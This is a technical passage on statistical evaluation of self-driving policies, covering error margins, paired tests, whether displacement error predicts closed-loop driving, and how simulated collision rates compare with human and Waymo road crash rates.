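$$\text{SE}(p_1 - p_2) = \sqrt{\text{SE}(p_1)^2 + \text{SE}(p_2)^2}$$

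A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to be chance alone. The table applies this to the at-fault rates of 0.7% and 2.1% from Cornelisse and colleagues' main comparison:

| Independent scenes per policy | SE of 0.7% | SE of 2.1% | SE of the difference | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.08 points | 0.14 points | 0.17 points | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 points | 0.45 points | 0.52 points | 2.7 |
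| 200 | 0.59 points | 1.01 points | 1.17 points | 1.2 |

With 10,000 scenes, the gap in collision rate is clearly not due to chance. With 200, the better policy would cause one or two collisions and the worse one about four, a difference that could easily be luck. A researcher needs about 1,100 scenes per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

The formula is unreliable when collisions are few. Bronstein and colleagues' human playback collided in about two of 18,593 segments, which they report as 0.01% ± 0.01%. An exact calculation gives a lopsided range, from 0.001% to 0.04%. With no collisions, the formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero, so that case needs a different method.

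### Vehicles in the same scene

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, but vehicles in the same scene are not, because they share traffic and a map, including any errors in the map. When two tested vehicles hit each other, the event counts as two collisions. If all collisions were of this kind and otherwise random, the true standard error would be 1.4 times what the formula gives.

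For $m$ vehicles per scene, the variance (the square of the standard error) grows by the factor:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two vehicles in the same scene. A test with 200 scenes of 20 vehicles each has 4,000 vehicles. If $\rho$ is only 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the test is as precise as one with about 1,400 independent vehicles.

Repeated runs through one scene have the same problem. In Cornelisse and colleagues' 200 interactive scenes, the at-fault rate was 4.9% for plain self-play and 2.6% for self-play with 30 minutes of human data. That gap is 3.8 standard errors if each policy's 2,000 runs are independent, but only 1.2 if the ten runs through a scene always end the same way. The actual figure is between these two, and calculating it would require the results for each scene.

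### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random numbers, and a different starting number, or *seed*, produces a different network. Dauner and colleagues trained TransFuser, a driving model that uses cameras and laser scans, three times with the same settings. The three networks scored 83.3, 84.0 and 84.4 in NAVSIM. Three other models they tested scored 83.4, 83.8 and 84.0, all within TransFuser's range, so these results do not show which design is best.

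More test scenes would not help here, because they make one network's score more precise without showing how another network trained the same way would score. TransFuser's three scores have a standard deviation of 0.56. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the method's average is about 1.4 points either way.

The gap of 8.4 standard errors is likewise strong evidence that one of these networks causes fewer collisions than the other, but weaker evidence about the training methods. Cornelisse and colleagues list a single seed in their training settings, and their main table covers the "best trained policies". However, the policies with 3 and 30 hours of human data also had low at-fault rates, which makes a lucky seed less likely.

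Distelzweig and colleagues publish no error margins, because repeated training runs would take too much computing time. That is a good reason for leaving out the variation between seeds, but they could estimate the variation between scenes without further training. PDM's 3.6-point lead over PPO is about two standard errors, by a rough calculation that treats all successful runs of a policy as equally good. The 22-point gap in goal rates is far larger than chance could explain.

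### What a ± can mean

Published tables use the same symbol for quite different quantities:

| Source | Meaning of the margin |
|---|---|
| Bronstein and colleagues | 95% interval over test segments |
| Vinitsky and colleagues, in their plots | a band as wide as two standard errors |
| Dauner and colleagues, for TransFuser | standard deviation over three training runs |
| Cornelisse and colleagues (2026), main table | not defined |

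A reported margin can be too small to include the variation between scenes. In Nocturne, Vinitsky and colleagues report a collision rate of 38.2% ± 0.1% for behaviour cloning. Their 200 scenes contain at most 4,000 tested vehicles, and even if all 4,000 were independent, the standard error would be 0.8 points. The 0.1 therefore leaves out the variation between scenes, and probably describes how little the five training runs differed on the same 200 scenes.

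Cornelisse and colleagues report margins of 0.3 and 0.5 percentage points for their two at-fault rates. These margins are about three and a half times the standard errors expected for 10,000 independent scenes. If the margins are standard errors, the gap between the policies is 2.4 standard errors, and if they are 95% margins, it is 4.7. Either would support the finding, but a smaller gap might be convincing under only one of these readings.

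### Testing both policies on the same scenes

Some scenes are hard for every policy. If both policies drive the same scenes, a researcher can compare them scene by scene, so a hard scene doesn't count against only one of them.

*McNemar's test* does this for pass-or-fail results. It ignores the scenes in which both policies fail or both succeed. Let $b$ be the number of scenes in which only the first policy fails and $c$ the number in which only the second fails. If the policies were equally good, each of these scenes would be as likely to go one way as the other, and the following value would rarely be beyond 2 or −2:

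$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose two policies are run on the same 10,000 scenes, and the first fails in 70 and the second in 210. If they never fail in the same scene, $b$ is 70, $c$ is 210 and $z$ is −8.4, the same as without pairing. If they share 50 failures, $b$ is 20, $c$ is 160 and $z$ is −10.4. The failure rates are the same in both cases, but the shared failures strengthen the evidence that the policies differ.

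Pairing can't make up for a very small test. In a test of 200 scenes, one policy might fail in one scene and the other in four. Even if both fail in the first policy's one bad scene, their outcomes differ in only three scenes. If the policies were equally good, three such scenes would split 3–0 one way or the other a quarter of the time. With so few differing scenes, this direct calculation is better than the formula for $z$.

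McNemar's test needs one result per scene for each policy. When a scene has several vehicles or several runs, or when the measure is an average such as ADE or a composite score, a *bootstrap over scenes* works better:

1. Draw as many scenes as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the vehicles and runs of each drawn scene together, for both policies.
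3. Compute the measure for each policy and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval to report.

Each draw keeps the vehicles from one scene together, so the interval accounts for their correlation without an estimate of $\rho$. But the scenes must be independent of each other. Several nine-second windows in WOMD can come from one 20-second recording and contain the same cars, so if a test includes more than one window per recording, the draw should be over recordings instead of scenes.

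### A reporting template

The template below covers the results and should appear with the test settings listed earlier. Its last column gives the values for Nocturne's APPO policy.

| Item | What to report | Nocturne's APPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | scenes, tested vehicles and runs per scene, training runs | 200 scenes, up to 20 vehicles in each, 5 training runs |
| Outcomes | exclusive shares that add up to 100% | 71.7% reached the goal, 20.3% collided, 8.0% did neither |
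| Contacts | road users and road edges separately, all and at-fault | 20.3% for everything together |
| Displacement | ADE, FDE and what happens after a contact | 3.1 m and 6.1 m, vehicles drive on |
| Human reference | expert playback under the same rules | 4.9% collided and 100% arrived, apparently without the removal rule |
| Composite score | formula, weights and version, next to its components | none |
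| Margins | what ± means and what varies | ± 0.8 points on collisions, probably over training runs |
| Comparison | cases in which only one of the two policies failed | requires the results for each vehicle |

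## Whether staying close to the log predicts good driving

ADE and FDE measure how closely a policy matches a human driver, but many researchers also treat them as a sign of how well it drives. That is justified only if policies that stay closer to the log tend to crash less and reach their goals more often. Whether they do depends on which policies the researcher compares and whether the error comes from an open-loop or closed-loop test.

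Most of the evidence concerns open-loop error, because researchers want to use it instead of simulation. Studies usually summarise the relationship with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for unrelated measures and 1 or −1 for measures with a perfect linear relationship. A good error measure should fall as driving quality rises, giving a correlation near −1, although some studies leave out the minus sign.

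### Early results

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator. They measured each network's steering error on recorded drives, which is an open-loop measure but not a displacement, and then had each network drive 25 trips in a town it had not seen. Among the better half of the networks, the absolute correlation between mean squared steering error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39. Two networks had the same error, 0.0066, but one completed 1 trip and the other 14.

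The 0.39 probably understates the relationship, because leaving out the worse half narrows the range of errors and a success rate from 25 trips has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points. The correlation rose to 0.77 when Codevilla and colleagues added images from cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right, which resemble what a car sees after it has turned off course. An open-loop test is more informative if it includes situations the policy would have to recover from.

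Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, found that the best imitators could be the worst drivers. They ran planners on 1,118 nuPlan scenes. The open-loop score falls as displacement and heading errors over eight seconds grow, and all scores run from 0 to 100:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, IDM traffic |
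|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score although its only inputs are the centre line of its lane and its own recent motion, so it has no information about other vehicles. Karnchanachari and colleagues found the same pattern in their own nuPlan tests, where learned planners did better in open loop and IDM did better in closed loop. In the table, IDM also beats all four learned planners in replayed traffic, so its lead does not depend on IDM controlling the other vehicles.

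For the first six planners, the rank correlation (which uses only their order) between the open-loop score and the score in replayed traffic is −0.89. Higher is better on both, so the correlation should be positive if staying close to the log predicts good driving. Adding PDM-Hybrid, the seventh planner, weakens it to −0.47. PDM-Hybrid's network adjusts only the part of PDM's path more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds, so the car drives the same way as under PDM, but the open-loop score doubles from 42 to 84. An eight-second displacement error can therefore change greatly without any change in the driving.

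In another test, Dauner and colleagues reduced the IDM planner's maximum acceleration from 1 to 0.1 metres per second squared. At that rate a car needs at least 100 seconds to reach 10 metres per second from a standstill. The open-loop score rose from 38 to 48, while the closed-loop score in IDM traffic fell from 77 to 54.

### A planner that cannot see

On nuScenes, researchers usually report open-loop displacement as "L2 error", the straight-line distance between planned and recorded positions. Zhai and colleagues' small network, which has no camera input, had an average L2 error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD and 1.03 metres for UniAD, which both use cameras.

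The network's error was 0.97 metres when given only the car's past positions. Adding acceleration lowered it to 0.49 metres, and then adding speed lowered it to 0.35. Finally, adding a command to turn left, turn right or go straight lowered it further, but the researchers derived that command from where the human went in the next three seconds. Nearly 70% of the heading angles in the nuScenes training data are within about 11 degrees of straight ahead, so continuing the present motion is usually a good prediction.

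According to *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, when camera-based models receive the car's speed, acceleration and heading, those inputs largely determine the planned path and the models make less use of the images. A low L2 error on nuScenes is therefore poor evidence that a model can perceive traffic.

Zhai and colleagues call their network an impractical toy, and closed-loop tests confirm it. The network successfully completed none of the 220 short routes in Bench2Drive, each of which contains a dangerous situation. Its L2 error was 3.64 metres, the highest of the models listed in *iPad* (2025), which introduces a driving model of the same name. *DriveE2E* (2025) reports that the network also had the highest L2 error and drove worst on another benchmark. It concludes that open-loop error remains useful when the scenes are difficult and varied enough.

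### Correlations across driving models

Harder scenes can expose a planner that receives no information about its surroundings, but they do not necessarily help rank planners that receive it. The table gives some Bench2Drive results from *iPad*. The driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each collision or other violation.

| Model | L2 error | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
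| DriveTransformer | 0.62 m | 63.5 |
| UniAD | 0.73 m | 45.8 |
| VAD | 0.91 m | 42.4 |
| iPad | 0.97 m | 65.0 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 m | 64.2 |
| TCP | 1.70 m | 40.7 |
| TCP, planned path only | 1.70 m | 59.9 |
| Zhai and colleagues' network | 3.64 m | 18.1 |

Across the eleven models and variants with both an L2 error and a driving score, the rank correlation between the two is −0.26. It is about zero without the network with no camera input. One reason is that L2 error does not measure how a model's output is turned into steering and braking. The two TCP variants do this differently, and their driving scores differ by 19 points even though their L2 error is the same. A trained program also drove the reference paths in Bench2Drive, so a low L2 error there shows that a model resembles that program, not a human.

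*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compares seven models under a stricter version of the driving score and reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between that score and L2 error, but the seven pairs of numbers in its table give −0.14. Neither value is statistically significant, but with seven models only a rank correlation beyond about ±0.79 would be. The paper presents the result as confirmation that displacement error does not predict driving performance, but seven models are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship.

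The same study finds a much stronger correlation, 0.90, between the driving score and the NAVSIM score for eight models. The NAVSIM score is also based on a single planned path, but it measures safety and progress instead of distance from the human's path. Progress was the best single predictor, at 0.83. The collision measure's correlation was only 0.45, partly because the models' scores on it varied so little, from 97.8% to 99.5%. A test that takes little compute can apparently predict closed-loop results fairly well if it measures the right things. With only eight models, though, the true correlation could be as low as about 0.5.

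*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used a larger sample of 82 versions of the TransFuser driving model, which differed in network type, inputs and length of training. The study ran them on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. Codevilla and colleagues' two best steering measures had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. The open-loop FDE of the planned path had a higher correlation than both, but no earlier measure, including FDE, exceeded 0.61. FDE therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in driving scores.

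This is the best evidence that open-loop displacement error contains some information about driving quality. It may overstate how much, because Aich and colleagues created some of the versions by randomly switching off 10% to 30% of a network during the test. A damaged network is easier to tell from an intact one than two good networks are from each other.

### Displacement in closed loop

Closed-loop displacement error includes the consequences of a policy's own mistakes, so one might expect it to predict driving quality better. The BehaviorBench results of Distelzweig and colleagues allow a comparison of three policies:

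| Policy | ADE, Random1k | Score, Random1k | ADE, Interactive1k | Score, Interactive1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (imitation) | 3.6 m | 47.7 | 3.7 m | 27.7 |
| IDM (rules) | 6.5 m | 55.2 | 7.4 m | 15.1 |
| PPO (self-play) | 6.6 m | 58.8 | 6.5 m | 46.7 |

The errors and the scores come from separate runs under different protocols. Each policy's ADE was measured while it served as a traffic model under the rules of the Waymo realism challenge, and its score was measured while it drove a single car among IDM vehicles. The comparison therefore relates a policy's general resemblance to the log to its success as a planner.

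On Random1k, ADE ranks the three policies in the reverse order of their scores. SMART stays closest to the human by a wide margin but has the lowest score, and it also comes last in the other seven kinds of traffic. On Interactive1k, ADE correctly ranks IDM last but still ranks SMART above PPO, even though PPO scores 19 points higher. Some of SMART's low score probably reflects the task, since the model normally receives no destination and a missed goal counts as zero. But it also left the road more often than the other planners, which is a driving failure.

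Among the three driving styles of Distelzweig and colleagues' self-play network, choosing the one with the lowest ADE would similarly mean choosing the one that crashed most. On Interactive1k, ADE was 7.3 metres for the aggressive style, 9.5 metres for the normal one and 9.8 metres for the cautious one. The aggressive style stayed closest to the log because its target speed was nearest to the average speed in the recordings. It had the most collisions in the separate test among IDM cars.

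In Cornelisse and colleagues' June 2026 study, however, adding 30 minutes of human data to self-play reduced both ADE and at-fault collisions, perhaps because the cars drove more slowly and swerved less. Neither study tested enough policies to establish a reliable correlation between closed-loop ADE and driving quality.

### Why a small error can go with bad driving

Several paths through a scene may be safe, but the log contains only one of them. Suppose half of all drivers pass 2 metres to the left of a traffic island and half pass 2 metres to the right. A plan to pass on the left is 0 metres from the human half the time and 4 metres away the other half, so its average error at the island is 2 metres. A plan to drive straight into the island is always 2 metres from the human, so it has the same average error. With squared errors, which many researchers use in training, the plan that crashes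 scores better, averaging 4 square metres against 8.

A similar problem arises when a planner chooses a different lane from the human. Dauner and colleagues show a scene in which the IDM planner does this and drives safely, but gets a low open-loop score. PDM-Open predicts the human's lane and gets a high score, but in closed loop its small errors build up until it leaves the road.

Averaging displacement error hides rare but serious mistakes. Suppose one moment in 100 is critical. Model A is 0.3 metres off in ordinary moments and 3 metres off in critical ones, so its average error is 0.33 metres. Model B is always 0.35 metres off. Model A has the lower average, although its error in critical moments is almost nine times Model B's. Such moments are even rarer in real recordings. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo driving for rare and difficult situations in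 *WOD-E2E*, and only about 0.03% of the distance qualified.

The danger of an error also depends on what is nearby. Aich and colleagues point out that a planner that wrongly merges left can have the same error as one that wrongly merges right, even if there is a car alongside on only one side. An error of half a metre is harmless in the middle of an empty lane but may cause a collision next to a parked lorry. The same is true of errors along the path. In the missed-braking example, a final displacement of 2 metres was enough for a crash.

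Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors in situations where the network was unsure. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network several times and checking how much its predictions changed. The weighted error had a correlation of 0.69 with the driving score, compared with at most 0.61 for the older measures. This suggests that errors in unfamiliar situations matter more, although the measure also combines several errors with tuned weights, which may have raised its correlation.

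An open-loop test also leaves out what happens after the first few seconds. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the example of a planner that drives slightly too slowly. The difference is tiny over four seconds, but on a longer route the car may miss a green light, wait through the red phase and run out of time.

### Asking people to rate the paths

To account for acceptable paths that the log doesn't contain, Xu and colleagues had experts rate three possible five-second paths in each scene from 0 to 10, and made sure that at least one scored above 6. Their Rater Feedback Score measures how closely a model's path matches the rated ones. A model can therefore score well by taking a good path that the recorded driver did not take, such as steering partly off the road to avoid an accident.

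Displacement error and human ratings can still agree. *HERMES* (2026) lists three language-model-based planners on this dataset with ratings of 6.3, 6.5 and 6.9 and five-second ADEs of 4.1, 3.7 and 3.6 metres. Both measures rank the planners in the same order, but this would happen by chance one time in six with three planners. Some agreement is also expected because both measures depend on the distance to reference paths.

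The experts' ratings also don't measure whether a model could recover from its own errors, because the experts judged short paths in open loop. The ratings do show which of several manoeuvres people prefer, which is useful where the recorded driver's choice was only one of many.

### Where displacement error is useful

Displacement error requires only the planned or driven path and the log, with no labels for the surrounding traffic and no rule for assigning blame. In open loop, it is also the same every time for a given set of proposed paths. A closed-loop test in CARLA can take hours per model, and according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, the driving score of a single model varies by about 5 points between runs. This variation is larger than the gap between UniAD and VAD in the Bench2Drive table.

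The strongest case for open-loop error comes from comparing larger and smaller versions of the same model. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained Waymo models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters on up to 447,000 hours of driving. As they increased training compute, open-loop displacement error and the number of failures in 30-second closed-loop simulations both fell steadily. They conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance, and attribute earlier negative findings partly to comparisons between models with different designs and training objectives.

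This result is less surprising given how Baniodeh and colleagues defined failure. A run failed if the policy caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human, so two of the three conditions measure closeness to the log. They also adjusted how assertively each model drove so that all of them had a similar balance between too much and too little progress, which removed a difference in driving style that could have weakened the relationship.

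*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) avoids the problem with the definition by reporting goals and collisions separately. As its behaviour-cloning policy trained on more scenes, open-loop error, goal rate and collision rate all improved along similar curves. Cornelisse and colleagues' imitation policies also improved in both open and closed loop with more human data. Both studies changed only the amount of training data, which improved both predictions and driving. The three driving styles in BehaviorBench differed in the network's objective, and the style with the lowest ADE had the most collisions.

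Open-loop error is therefore a reasonable daily check for an engineer adding data to one imitation model. It is a poor way to choose between a rule-based planner, an imitation model and a self-play policy, because they make errors in different situations and with different consequences. Open-loop error is also more trustworthy where road users interact little. According to *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate traffic forecasts, simple distance errors are often sufficient in such settings, for example on highways.

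Dauner and colleagues suggest comparing planned and human paths over about the first two seconds, the part that affects how the car moves before it plans again. This would have prevented PDM-Hybrid from doubling its score without driving differently.

Closed-loop ADE is most useful for checking whether a policy behaves as other drivers would expect. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) recommends reading it as a measure of similarity to human behaviour, not of accuracy. A large ADE can indicate odd habits produced by self-play, but ADE also rises when the policy chooses a sensible lane that differs from the one in the log, so someone still has to look at the runs to find the cause.

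A team that wants to rely on open-loop displacement error can first test it on its own models. It could save 20 versions of a network during training, run each in closed loop once, and check whether the versions with lower displacement error also collide less and reach more goals. If they do, the team can use displacement error instead of simulation between full tests. It would need to repeat the check after changing the network's design, the training objective or the intended driving style.

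## What a simulated collision rate says about road safety

Collisions in simulated tests are measured per run, while road statistics are given in crashes per mile or kilometre. The conversion takes only a few steps, but each requires an assumption, and the result is far less meaningful than it looks.

### From runs to kilometres

In their June 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues counted 62 at-fault contacts in 10,000 runs of self-play with human data. If every run lasts nine seconds, the conversion goes like this:

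1. The 10,000 runs add up to 90,000 seconds, or 25 hours of driving.
2. Dividing by 62 gives one contact every 1,450 seconds, or 24 minutes.
3. At an assumed average speed of 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the car covers 900 km in 25 hours, so it causes one contact every 14.5 km.

The runs were actually shorter, because a car leaves the scene when it reaches its goal. Using the average drive times from the same study changes the comparison between the two policies:

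| | Self-play, no human data | Self-play with human data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault contacts in 10,000 runs | 213 | 62 | 3.4 |
| Time per contact, if runs last 9 s | 7 min | 24 min | 3.4 |
| Time per contact, with average drives of 3.8 s and 6.4 s | 3 min | 17 min | 5.8 |

Both policies cover nearly the whole route in almost every run, so they drive about the same distance. The policy without human data therefore causes 3.4 times as many contacts per kilometre, but 5.8 times as many per hour. Distance is the better basis because a car shouldn't get a worse score just for finishing the same trip sooner.

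The speed is a guess. The route length of about 46 metres, estimated earlier from this study's displacement errors, would instead give a total of 460 km and one contact every 7.4 km. The distance is therefore uncertain by at least a factor of two, but this uncertainty is small compared with the difference between simulation and the road.

Recorded human driving shows how far a simulated collision rate can be from a real crash rate. In Waymax, recorded human drivers collide in 0.61% of eight-second runs when they are played back among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). At 10 metres per second, that is one collision every 13 km, so a person with a 13 km commute would crash, on average, once per trip to work.

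### How often people crash

Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) cite human crash rates of one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km in San Francisco. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give the national figure more precisely, as 829,000 km. This is close to the figure in RAND's *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), which used a 2013 rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or one per 847,000 km.

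The San Francisco figure comes from a study of ride-hail drivers between 2016 and 2018. According to Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*, the study covered 5.6 million miles and found one crash per 15,414 miles. Cruise, a self-driving company, took part in the research with General Motors and two university transport institutes. It had an interest in a high human crash rate, which makes self-driving cars look better by comparison.

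The two rates differ 33-fold, mostly because they cover different kinds of crashes in different places. UMTRI, one of the institutes, explains the problem in *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023). National crash data include only crashes reported to the police, which tend to be more damaging. Crash rates also differ between city streets and motorways, but the national mileage data do not separate the two. The San Francisco researchers monitored the driving itself, so they could count minor crashes too, and they left out some of the faster roads.

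The national rate also counts a crash between two cars once, although it involves two drivers. If every crash involved two cars, the average driver would be in a crash every 415,000 km. A simulated rate for a single tested car is more comparable to this per-driver figure.

The simulated policy drives 14.5 km per collision, about 1,700 times worse than the San Francisco figure of 24,800 km. Some of this difference comes from the test, because the simulator counts even the lightest touch as a collision, replayed cars do not brake to avoid one, and WOMD contains an unusual number of merges and turns. Recording errors probably add little here, since replaying the exact human actions in the same simulator produced no collisions.

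Light touches alone cannot explain the gap. According to the reconstruction given earlier, only one of the policy's contacts changed the car's velocity by more than 15 miles per hour, the level at which serious injury becomes much more likely. One such crash in 900 km is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one per 160 km to one per 36,000 km. Even at the lowest of these rates, and if only one in ten of these crashes hurt anyone, there would be an injury every 360,000 km, compared with Kalra and Paddock's figure of one reported injury per 2.1 million km for human driving. The rest of the difference must come from the unresponsive traffic, the choice of scenes or the policy's driving, and we cannot tell from the collision rate how much each contributes.

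### What a perfect score would show

Suppose a policy completes all $n$ runs without a collision. If its true collision probability per run is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time is:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 runs without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or one collision every 300 km at 90 metres per run. The next table applies the formula to larger tests, including hypothetical ones that use every hour of a dataset once. The nuPlan total of 1,282 hours comes from Distelzweig and colleagues.

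| Driving without a collision | Distance at 10 m/s | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 nine-second scenarios | 900 km | one per 300 km |
| All 44,097 WOMD validation scenarios | 4,000 km | one per 1,300 km |
| All 570 hours of WOMD | 20,500 km | one per 6,800 km |
| All 1,282 hours of nuPlan | 46,000 km | one per 15,400 km |
| 830,000 nine-second scenarios | 74,000 km | one per 24,800 km |
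| 28 million nine-second scenarios | 2.5 million km | one per 829,000 km |

Even a run without collisions through all of WOMD or nuPlan would be too short to rule out a crash rate worse than that of San Francisco's ride-hail drivers. If there is one collision, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the number of scenarios needed rises from 830,000 to 1.3 million. Repeating the same scenes would add little, because the runs are not independent.

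Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for real test drives. If $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a failure, then the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence $C$ is:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}$$

They also calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was 20% better than people, with an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it was real. Both rows use 95% confidence:

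| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles needed to match it | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles needed to show a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Even these distances are underestimates, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. They concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test driving alone before selling them, and listed simulation among the methods that could supplement test driving.

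### Simulating millions of kilometres

Simulation can now cover this distance very cheaply. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report that driving in Gigaflow costs under $5 per million kilometres. At $5, RAND's 275 million miles would cost about $2,200. Their policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, counting both collisions and departures from the road. That is 3.6 times the distance between police-reported crashes in the US, even though the simulated figure also includes minor contacts.

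This result came from a special test setup in which the same network drove all 50 vehicles in each simulation, with the penalties for collisions and leaving the road set to the top of their training range. The vehicles started with space around them and drove for ten minutes at a time. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement used in training. They also added 10 centimetres on each side to the vehicle size the drivers perceived, which gave them an extra safety margin. The stated 17.5 years of driving between incidents implies an average speed of only about 20 km/h.

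The same paper shows how much the collision rate depends on the other vehicles. Among IDM cars in Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions, or one every 19 km at 10 metres per second. Counting only the five that the researchers blamed on the policy gives one every 700 km. The distance in self-play is more than 4,000 times as long as that.

One reason is that when one driver makes a mistake, the other may still prevent a collision by braking or swerving. In the long self-play test, the other driver was always cautious and used the same network. In their attempt to reproduce Gigaflow, Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated driver a random collision penalty between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, one of the two vehicles had a penalty below 0.1, compared with about 18% expected from random pairing. The other driver's level of caution made little difference. A traffic model without careless drivers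 therefore leaves out a major cause of collisions.

Copies of a policy can also avoid each other by following a rule that no human driver expects. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters in which one car on a main road and another on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. No cars collided, but in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars, the outcome changed in only one encounter. This policy would have a perfect collision rate in a self-play test at these junctions, but a human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait.

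The 3 million km figure therefore measures how reliably these vehicles drive together, which is useful for simulating orderly traffic. To learn more about a single car, researchers could put one cautious vehicle among the aggressive and careless drivers that Gigaflow can also produce, and measure how far it drives before a collision. Simulation is cheap enough that they could run this test over long distances.

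### What the tests leave out

Most of these policies receive the exact positions and speeds of the road users around them. A real car has to estimate these from its sensors, which can miss a pedestrian or register a shadow as an obstacle. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that their work largely omits perception. Sisask and colleagues, who want their policy to drive in Tartu, Estonia, think it is realistic to assume a perfect map but not perfect detection of other vehicles. They plan to add hidden objects and detection errors to training.

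*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a step towards closing this gap. A policy trained in Gigaflow's style teaches a network that drives from sensor data. As the network practises in traffic, the teacher supplies the right action for each situation the network reaches, as in DAgger. After further training to adapt its perception to realistic images, the network scored 14.6 points higher on the HUGSIM benchmark than one trained by behaviour cloning. It scored only 3.1 points higher than one trained by DAgger with a single learning car, so most of the gain came from practising with corrections, not from self-play. HUGSIM is still a simulator, but it can reveal crashes caused by misread images.

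Many simulators also lack the rules that keep vehicles apart in real traffic. Nocturne and BehaviorBench do not simulate traffic lights, so a policy cannot run a red light in either. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that running a red light does not lower the score in nuPlan. Simulating traffic lights does not ensure that a policy learns to obey them. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. Their policy sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line through the oncoming lane, which accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they reviewed.

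Neither benchmark shows how pedestrians would respond to the car. When Sisask and colleagues had a pedestrian use a crosswalk in 64 test scenes, their policy drove across in front of the pedestrian in 15% of cases. This can be frightening or dangerous without increasing the collision rate.

Rare events are missing because the test covers too little distance. GM's *Training driving AI at 50,000× real time* gives as examples a mattress on the road, a burst fire hydrant and a power cut in San Francisco that disabled traffic lights. An event that a driver meets once in 100,000 km has less than a 1% chance of appearing in a 900 km test. Developers can add such events by hand, but then the collision rate depends on which ones they thought of and how often they included them.

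There is little direct evidence of how well results in replayed or IDM traffic carry over to traffic with real drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues (2026) call this an open question. To test it directly, researchers would need to run several policies both in simulation and on the road, then check whether those with fewer simulated collisions also crash less on the road.

### Counting crashes on the road

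Companies with cars in service can count real crashes and divide by the distance driven. Waymo (2023) did this for 7.14 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, using crashes that US rules require companies to report. It compared the rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, in crashes per million miles:

| | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
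| Crashes with any injury | 0.41 | 2.78 | 85% lower |
| Police-reported crashes | 2.1 | 4.85 | 57% lower |

The injury comparison is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with about 20 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, Waymo's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.1 to 1.2 per million miles, but even 1.2 is less than half the human rate.

Later studies cover much more driving. IIHS, the US insurance industry's research institute, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports an overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The source matters because IIHS does not make the cars. Results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

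Kalra and Paddock calculate that detecting a 20% improvement in injuries takes 161 million miles, so 50 million are too few. A gap as large as 81% can be detected much sooner. Fifty million miles are also too few to show that the death rate matches the human rate, which takes 275 million miles even if nobody dies.

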